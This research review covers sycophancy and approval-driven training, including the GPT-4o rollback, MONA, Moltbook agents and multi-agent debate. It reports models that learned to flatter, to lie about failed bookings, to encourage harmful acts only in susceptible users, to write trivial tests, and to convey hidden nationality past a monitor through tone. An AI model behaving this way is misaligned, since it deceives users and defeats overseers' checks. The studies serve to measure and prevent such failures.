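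| Instructions | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

They then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one version of the assistant. Another 198 people used it for feedback on emails they had written. They also tested a fourth version, which was only mildly sycophantic.

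People rated the objective assistant as significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the one without instructions. Yet the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly. In the policy discussions, people changed their minds about equally often whichever version they talked to, though those who talked to the objective one were more likely to become less confident in their opinions.

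The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the assistant without instructions, so a developer who trained on these ratings would have little reason to make that assistant more flattering. The developer would still have a reason to avoid the objective version.

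## The GPT-4o update and training on users' thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model much more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Part of the new training reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company explained what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

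The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and users' feedback that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night, the company tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

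### What changed in the reward

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, each with its own weight, for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and is liked by users. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The update also added a separate reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

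OpenAI believes that, together, these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the correction. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the advantage of flattery is

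2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

This is −0.4 at w = 0.2 and +0.2 at w = 0.4. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, with a pressure of β = 5, a model that flattered users in 30% of its answers before training would do so in 5% afterwards at w = 0.2 and in 54% at w = 0.4. Only the weights of the two signals differ between these cases, and the scores each signal gives stay the same.

OpenAI knows what it changed and how the model then behaved, but its explanation of how the changes led to the behavior is partly a guess. It wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have been the most direct test.

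It is also unclear how much users' thumbs ratings had mattered before this update. OpenAI describes them in its first account as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but in its second as an additional signal introduced with the update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

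### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions (offline evaluations) covering subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results were generally good, but none of the tests that informed the launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. The new model seemed popular. But the test was unlikely to reveal flattery, because it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-up by flattering people would do well on the test too.

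The clearest warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model and know OpenAI's rules for its behaviour. Some of them said the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported in this round of testing, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it later said that going with the numbers was the wrong decision.

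OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests showed that users liked the model.

Some of OpenAI's other promises still depend on users' approval. The company planned to let volunteers try some models early and give feedback, offer a choice of personalities, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Those measures would help if people came to dislike flattery or avoided it when they had a choice.

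### Rating an answer about yourself

Unlike most paid raters, users judge answers to their own questions, which may be about their work, their plans or an argument with a friend. They also rate advice before they know whether it was any good.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why this feedback can reward bad behaviour. Users like to hear that they are right. They can't always see what an assistant has done, such as whether it booked a flight, and harm may appear only after they have rated the answer. Some users may also deliberately reward harmful answers.

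The assistant also has more information about a user than about a paid rater. It usually has none about the rater who will judge its answer, so flattery has to work on raters in general. A user's messages reveal their opinions and worries, so the assistant can learn what pleases each kind of user. Raters who chat with the assistant themselves are an exception, because their messages reveal information about them too.

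Companies still have good reasons to want this feedback. It is free, it can help an assistant suit different people, and satisfied users tend to come back.

### Learning whom to flatter

Months before the GPT-4o incident, Williams and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. Their main model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, used the simulated feedback to label the best and worst, and trained the model to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst. The experiment used 128,000 opening situations of four types.

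| Situation | What won approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful desire | To encourage violence, drug use or theft |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Hiding the failure | To lie about the booking or discourage the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user's good mood after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
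| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme opinions |

The model learned these habits within a few rounds. At first every simulated user rewarded them, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy, where many people value hard truths. So the researchers made only some of the therapy users susceptible. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged them. The other users seemed independent and gave better feedback.

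Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving other users appropriate advice. It did so even in versions where the descriptions of susceptible users did not call them gullible.

It makes sense that such a small minority was enough. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's approval by 1 point and lowers anyone else's by 1 point. If the model must treat everyone the same way, encouragement raises total approval only if more than half of users are susceptible. But if it can tell the two groups apart, it can raise total approval by encouraging only the susceptible users, however few there are, as long as it has enough examples to learn the difference.

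The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were not very effective. Safety examples made little difference to the therapy model, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about the booking to talking people out of travelling, which was harder to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful models often scored about the same as before training, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference.

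These were small models from 2024, and their users were programs that the researchers had instructed to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn if a few real people reward bad advice, but not how often they do. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned the same behavior.

### Why users don't correct the signal

Naveed and Fain mention an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. People can also recognise sycophancy. In one experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, a difference of 2.32 standard deviations. But users who click a thumbs-up button aren't asked to judge whether the answer was truthful or sycophantic.

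Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattering advice about their conflicts affects people. They first tested 11 models, which on average endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged that all of these posters were, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

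The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical assistant. The table shows how people who received support differed from those who received criticism.

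| | Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style | Imagined dispute, varying its stated source | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received criticism. Yet people rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the supportive assistant 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

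The supportive assistant therefore gets better ratings and more users. The ratings would correct this only if users noticed that the advice had harmed them and rated it badly. But a user who never apologises doesn't find out how the other person would have responded, and the other person, who would have liked an apology, doesn't rate the answer. Participants often described the sycophantic assistants as objective or honest, so many may not have suspected that anything was wrong.

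The experiments had no neutral assistant, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from support and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues left it out because people tended to read neutral replies as mild support. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one in an experiment where 1,099 people discussed a conflict in a single conversation. Those with a sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than those with a neutral one, and were no worse at considering that person's perspective. Criticism may therefore account for some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions.

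Ibrahim and colleagues also studied longer use, which matters for OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic assistant consistently found it more helpful than people with the other assistants found theirs, and felt increasingly understood by it. By the end they were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family.

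They were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people, scoring it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with others. The effect is small, but a company that tracked only satisfaction with the assistant would have missed it. Three weeks may be too short for people to tire of flattery, but they showed no sign of starting to.

When 500 people talked to all three assistants without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Letting users choose a personality would give this minority what they want, but many others would choose the sycophantic one.

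### Approving steps in advance

So far approval looks like a poor substitute for good results, but some researchers want to use it deliberately because rewarding results has its own dangers. In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent picks the action its overseer would rate most highly after careful thought, rather than the one it expects to best achieve some goal. It has no reason to follow a plan the overseer would object to, even if the plan would work.

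Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages each action according to

reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

whereas MONA uses

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer approves a step if it seems likely to be useful later, so the agent can still learn to carry out long plans. But the overseer must judge the step without seeing how it turned out, and training gives the agent no credit for later rewards.

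In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, not on whether they were thorough. The second depended on the share of those tests that the program passed. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1 point, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests or 100% of the trivial ones. The totals are 1.6 and 2, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA compares only the first scores, which are equal, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy.

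Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to write trivial tests under ordinary training. With MONA, which used the same rewards, the model earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern, and the monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could have without knowing the nationality.

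### Schemes that MONA stops, and flattery that it doesn't

MONA removes the incentive for a model to take one step in order to earn a reward at a later one. One of Williams and colleagues' models learned to persuade users to try something harmful, because this put them in a good mood and they gave better ratings later in the conversation. Under MONA, those later ratings would not count toward the earlier advice. The advice itself would need an overseer's approval, which a sensible overseer would not give.

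MONA does not prevent sycophancy, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent can please its rater in a single step. They prove that the agent still has an incentive to influence its approval for the current step, which could include misleading the overseer. The overseer could ask the agent to explain each action before approving it, but this would give the agent another opportunity to persuade. If the overseer were a user with a thumbs-up button, MONA would reward flattery as much as training without it would.

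To reduce sycophancy, Liang and colleagues instead propose showing raters a simulation of what happens after someone follows the advice. A rater who sees that flattering advice would end a friendship might rate it lower. But this makes approval depend on outcomes, which MONA is designed to avoid. Farquhar and colleagues tested this risk in the loan task by basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model would make from each summary. The model went back to conveying nationality through its tone.

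They therefore prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and help overseers judge each step better. Showing raters the consequences still seems promising for an assistant that answers one question at a time, because there are few steps to coordinate. It is riskier for an agent that works through a long task.

MONA also limits what an agent can achieve. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move top players first took for a blunder. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected that move. Because of this limit, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They intended it for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

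### What developers measured in 2026

Developers now report some sycophancy results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. The company also measured what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, and found slightly more of them. Reporting both is useful because a model could score well on a sycophancy test by criticising everything.

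Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models. A model that suspects a test may behave differently with real users. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the same problem in a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's audit conversations, signs inside the network suggested that the model's awareness of being in a test had affected a choice it made, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. These figures cover behaviour in general, so they don't show whether sycophancy scores are too low.

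OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. For example, general tests can miss a failure like that of the model that flattered only 2% of its users. Williams and colleagues suggest also examining suspicious conversations from the training data, but only the developer can do that.

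## Models competing for likes: a training experiment and the Moltbook network

The GPT-4o update rewarded a model for pleasing individual users. Advertisers, politicians and influencers compete for the approval of a whole audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models for this kind of competition and checked whether the models' messages became less honest.

### Writing for twenty invented readers

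The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each had to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The researchers always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

The audience was 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one. The characters saw only the messages, so they couldn't check them against the source. They also had nothing to lose by choosing badly. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. No character would receive the case, so a false claim would not have affected them.

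El and Zou tried two training methods:

1. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages for each source. The researchers keep the one that most characters chose and train the model to write more like it.
2. Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each character said about the two messages.

The model went through 1,024 training examples once, which is fairly light optimisation. It then competed against its original version on 1,024 new sources.

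To detect harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each message. For sales pitches, the question was whether the message involved conduct that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive business practice. Speeches and posts counted as disinformation if they contained a number that was not in the source. This test catches a post by one trained model that raised a death toll from 78 to 80, but it misses false claims without numbers. It also flags correct numbers that a model added from its own knowledge. In two further questions, GPT-4o checked speeches for populist phrases, such as "the system is broken", and posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

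People checked 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts on each question. They agreed with 18 on each of four questions. On the question about dangerous or illegal acts, they agreed with 16, and in the other four cases GPT-4o had missed a harmful post.

### More votes and more invented numbers

The table shows how often each trained model beat its original version, and how often its messages were deceptive or contained invented numbers. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of the time.

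| Task and harm | Model | Wins, rejection fine-tuning | Wins, text feedback | Harm before training | Harm, rejection fine-tuning | Harm, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, deceptive claims | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, invented numbers | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
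| Social media, invented numbers | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

In the abstract they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, El and Zou report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with a 188.6% rise in disinformation. The figures for sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above an even split, while those for deceptive marketing and disinformation are increases relative to the original rate.

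Only the two social media figures come from the same trained model. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales made 5.7% more deceptive claims. The 14.0% increase came from the other Llama model, which gained 5.9 points. In the elections task, the Llama model that gained 4.9 points produced 26.2% more disinformation, and the 22.3% increase came from a Qwen model that gained 2.4 points.

The harms were rare before training, so a large percentage increase can mean only a few more messages. The 188.6% increase took Qwen from about 17 posts with invented numbers to 49, out of 1,024. The 14.0% increase took Llama from about 23 deceptive pitches to 27. GPT-4o judged every set of messages three times, and in two rounds it found 26 deceptive pitches each from the original and the trained Llama. The whole increase comes from the other round, in which it found 18 from the original and 28 from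 the trained model, so this result could easily be noise. The rounds repeated only the judging, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the models again.

Harm and approval did not always rise together. Llama invented fewer numbers on social media after training with either method, even though it won more often. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly more popular. Both models got worse with both methods on the other harms, including populist phrases and encouragement of dangerous acts.

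It is also unclear how much of the harm the audience rewarded. Suppose a share f of a model's messages contain an invented number, and these beat messages without one with probability w. Their share among the winning messages, which the model then learns to imitate, is

f² + 2 × f × (1 − f) × w

For Qwen's posts, f was 1.66%. The formula gives 2.0% if w is 0.6, and only 3.3% if posts with invented numbers always win. But after training with text feedback, 4.79% of the posts contained invented numbers. The counts are small, so chance could explain part of the difference. Qwen may also have learned a more general habit from the winning posts, such as adding vivid detail, which led it to invent more numbers. Or fine-tuning of any kind may have made it follow the instruction to be faithful less closely. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate these explanations,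 but El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals and with each other.

### A different audience, and real people

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city. The trained models again beat the originals, winning 52% to 59% of the time. Populist phrases and deceptive sales claims increased in every case. But invented numbers in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly. Invented numbers in social media posts rose by 77% for one of the four trained models and fell for the other three.

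The most consistent effect was a rise in populist language, which appeared in roughly a quarter of speeches before training and increased by a few percentage points afterwards. It is also the most debatable harm, because a promise to "fight for the people" isn't a false statement. El and Zou count it as a harm because such language can oversimplify issues and set groups against each other.

They also tested whether real people liked the trained model's writing. For 49 products, 38 participants chose between a pitch from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained version in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. The significance test overstates the certainty because it treats the choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them. The result suggests that approval from simulated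 readers can carry over to people. It does not show that people fell for deception, because very few of the pitches were deceptive.

Real audiences may also punish made-up claims more than simulated ones do. El and Zou point out that people can use outside knowledge to recognise false claims and penalise them.

### A network where agents vote

The agents on Moltbook, a social network that opened on 27 January 2026, receive approval but are not trained on it. The site works like the discussion forum Reddit, but its members are AI agents. They post in communities called "submolts", comment, and vote posts and comments up or down. Votes add to an agent's score, called karma. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer.

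An upvote doesn't change an agent's neural network, so it can affect the agent's next post only if the agent reads its scores, or its own notes about them, before writing. Researchers disagree about how much Moltbook agents remember. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes them as having no lasting memory between sessions, while *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists memory as one of the features that distinguish Moltbook from earlier agent societies.

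Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported on 10 March that Meta had agreed to buy the site. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) uses data up to 6 October, by which time about 185,000 agents had posted or commented. The number active each week had peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and then fallen more than tenfold. In October, agents were still adding about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of new agents were joining.

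### What an upvote was worth

Agents had little reason to vote carefully. Every 30 minutes, an agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook and follows it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files with the agents' behaviour over the first 40 days. A reference file encouraged agents to upvote helpful posts, but the checklist did not include upvoting until about 1 March.

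During those 40 days, 54% of posts and 97% of comments received no upvotes. Longer posts got hardly any more votes than shorter ones (a correlation of 0.06). Agents almost never downvoted anything, and the ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points and only four posts. De Marzo and colleagues found that a discussion with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit the two grow roughly in proportion.

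Instructions seem to have had more influence than votes. When the new checklist told agents not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. A limit on what new agents could do in their first 24 hours cut their average first-day actions from 33 to 4. These are before-and-after comparisons on a site that was changing quickly, so other events may have contributed. The new checklist also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% in the four days with data.

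### Drifting away from a persona

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless conclude that agents respond strongly to upvotes. They followed 148,000 agents over the site's first month. Many agents have a profile describing a persona, such as an assistant interested in philosophy. The researchers asked whether agents moved away from their personas after their most upvoted post.

Feng and colleagues used a program that converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two of these lists. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. For 9,214 agents with a persona and at least three posts, they compared the persona with the posts before and after the peak. Similarity fell for 71% of the agents, and the average fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

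Attributing this to upvotes requires knowing how much agents drift without them, and Feng and colleagues describe no comparison group. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity of everything written so far fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh, whether or not they had received upvotes. Comparing an agent's posts before and after almost any date would therefore tend to show some drift.

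Token posts could produce much of the rest. Agents could create units of a token called mbc-20 by posting a short block of code, and these posts made up 57% of the data, with 356,389 on 9 February alone. The researchers do not describe removing them before measuring drift. Suppose a token post has a similarity of 0.10 to an agent's persona, and the agent's other posts stay at 0.345. The average falls to 0.256 if about 36% of the agent's later posts are token posts. An agent that had a popular post in the first week and then started making token posts would appear to have abandoned its persona because of the upvotes.

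Token posts may also explain why the agents' posts had such low similarity to their own personas, even before the peak. Their scores were below 0.49, the typical similarity when the researchers paired posts and comments with randomly chosen personas.

Feng and colleagues also observe that agents with more upvotes on their best post drifted more. Votes may have caused the drift, but popular agents may also differ in other ways, such as having joined earlier. A better test would match each popular agent with a less popular one that joined on the same day and posted as often, and divide both agents' posts at the same date.

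Giving out upvotes at random would be even more convincing. *Good Question!* (2026) reports such an experiment on human users, comparing those who received an upvote from the researchers with a control group. The researchers also tested how the upvote worked, and found that it did not lead other users to add more votes and that its effect did not come from users reaching the score that unlocked extra privileges.

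### Do agents write more of what others like?

Li and colleagues used a stricter test. They divided each agent's posts into successive groups of ten. Within each group, they picked out the three posts with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and calculated the average embedding of each three. Then they checked whether the next ten posts moved toward the popular posts and away from the unpopular ones:

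net progress = (increase in distance from unpopular posts) − (increase in distance from popular posts)

Distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Suppose an agent's current posts are, on average, 0.30 from both its popular and unpopular posts. If its next ten are 0.25 from the popular posts and 0.35 from the unpopular ones, net progress is the movement toward the popular posts minus the movement toward the unpopular ones, or 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10, so the agent seems to be adjusting its posts to the votes.

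The real agents' net progress averaged about zero. Li and colleagues also shuffled the scores within each group of ten and repeated the calculation to see what net progress would look like if votes didn't matter. The real and shuffled results were nearly identical, whether they compared the agents' meaning or their wording.

Both teams used the same embedding program, but their measures can disagree because an agent can move away from its persona without moving toward what others upvoted. If the agent in the example switches to token posts that are 0.80 from both its popular and unpopular posts, both distances increase by 0.50 and net progress is zero, but Feng and colleagues' measure would record a large drift from its persona.

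The two studies also cover different agents. Net progress requires at least 20 posts per agent, while the average agent in Feng and colleagues' data wrote seven. The measure may miss a weak effect because many posts got no votes. If all ten posts in a group have a score of zero, the agent has no popular posts to imitate.

Still, Li and colleagues used shuffled scores as a comparison, which the persona study lacks. Their result also fits how the site works, since nobody trains the agents on the votes they receive, and often there are no votes to learn from. They also found that agents' posts did not become more similar to posts the agents had commented on, although language models often conform when they discuss a question in a small panel.

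### Posting more after a success

As further evidence, Feng and colleagues calculated the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one, for about 45,000 agents. They treat a share above 50% as a sign that the agent became more active. The average share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell steadily to about 35% for those with around 5 points. Among agents with less karma than that, the average varied too much to show a trend.

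Much of this pattern would appear even if upvotes had no effect. If an agent writes n posts and the most upvoted one is equally likely to be any of them, the average share that comes after it is

(n − 1) / (2n)

The percentage expected by chance is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten, and nearly 50% for one with a hundred. Agents with little karma usually have few posts, so an average of 35% is close to what we'd expect by chance and doesn't mean that success made them post less.

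Only the excess over 50% among high-karma agents needs another explanation, and it need not be encouragement. The measure counts posts without adjusting for how much time the agent had to write them. An agent that posts once a day for 20 days will have a share of 60% if its best post comes on the eighth day. Best posts on Moltbook probably tended to come early, because attention became scarcer. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the proportion of posts receiving a comment fell from 90% before 5 February, when Moltbook told agents to check in more often, to 32% afterwards.

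### Who was writing

Humans were behind some of the behaviour on Moltbook. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, anyone with basic technical knowledge could pose as an agent. People exploited security holes to stage one of the site's most famous posts, in which an agent seemed to urge others to invent a language that humans couldn't understand. Feng and colleagues mention a study by Ning Li that used the timing of posts to separate human influence from agents' independent activity, and found that humans had started many of the viral episodes.

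It is unclear how many people were behind the agents. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to agents, nearly all with just one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can have several X accounts, and 71% of these accounts had no description and the default picture, as one might expect if some people had created accounts in bulk. The two counts also cover different sets of agents.

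Posts written by people can distort studies of how agents respond to approval. If a person wrote an agent's most popular post, the votes rewarded the person's writing. A later change in the agent's posts might mean only that the person had stopped helping.

### Complaints about token spam

Feng and colleagues also argue that agents enforce their communities' norms. They looked at 160 submolts that were not about cryptocurrency, 47 of which had received token posts. Across these and other submolts that discussed the subject, they found 886 posts about token trading, 305 of them complaints. Some complained directly, for example that every other post was spam, while others only expressed annoyance. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 submolts that had both received and discussed token posts, and in 30 of the 60 that had discussed them without receiving any.

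Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, report no evidence that agents enforce norms. The two teams may disagree mainly about what counts as enforcement. Some agents complained as if token posts broke a rule, but a sanction also has to affect its recipient. In Vinitsky and colleagues' berry game, a second hit took 10 points from its target. A complaint on Moltbook took nothing from the agent that had posted the token, and that agent may never have read the complaint. Downvotes could have lowered its score, but agents rarely used them. There was also only about one complaint for every 2,000 token posts.

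The site's own attempt at enforcement is hard to judge. In its instructions of 14 February, Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion in the main community. Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167, but other posts fell almost as sharply, so cryptocurrency's share declined only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The share had fallen to 15% in the week before 25 February, when Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents and required new posts to pass a maths puzzle. It rose to 53% over the next week.

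## Language models that agree with one another in discussion

Moltbook's agents did not train on their upvotes. A few language models discussing a question and voting on the answer usually don't train on one another's approval either, and they gain nothing by winning one another's agreement. If they still defer to one another, training on people's approval may have taught them a general habit of agreeing. But other agents' answers are also evidence, so a model should give them some weight.

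### Debate with and without a judge

In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question separately and give their reasons. Each then reads the others' answers and reasons and answers again, for one or more rounds. Finally, the models vote or a separate judge model picks an answer. The models' weights stay fixed throughout, unlike when debate is used for training.

Developers hope the agents will correct each other's mistakes. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied five-round debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right. The agents were copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In debates without a judge, the researchers counted the disagreement as "collapsed" unless every agent ended up with the right answer. In debates with a judge, they counted it as collapsed if the judge picked a wrong answer. The table shows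 how often this happened on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning.

| Team | MMLU-Pro, no judge | MMLU-Pro, judge | CommonsenseQA, no judge | CommonsenseQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 62.7% | 45.8% | 81.7% | 41.3% |
| Two Llama | 62.1% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 41.2% |
| Three Qwen | 31.7% | 36.4% | 43.4% | 50.0% |
| Three Llama | 36.6% | 31.3% | 49.4% | 38.9% |

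The two definitions exaggerate how much judges help pairs. If two agents never changed their minds, their disagreement would always count as collapsed without a judge, but a judge who tossed a coin between their answers would be wrong only half the time. The real judges of these pairs did only a little better than a coin, getting about 41% of the CommonsenseQA disagreements wrong.

To find out whether deference caused the collapses, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score how much each agent copied others without reasoning for itself. Agents with higher scores abandoned right answers more often (correlation 0.90). The two measures overlap, however, because changing an answer to match others counted toward the score.

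The researchers also gave each agent one of eight instructions, ranging from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Pairs of Qwen agents did worst on CommonsenseQA when both were peacemakers, but accuracy varied only between 82.0% and 83.9% across all combinations.

### Abandoning right answers

Voting among several agents can make a debate look successful even if the discussion didn't help. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) therefore compared the majority vote after two rounds of debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. The study used ten different groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

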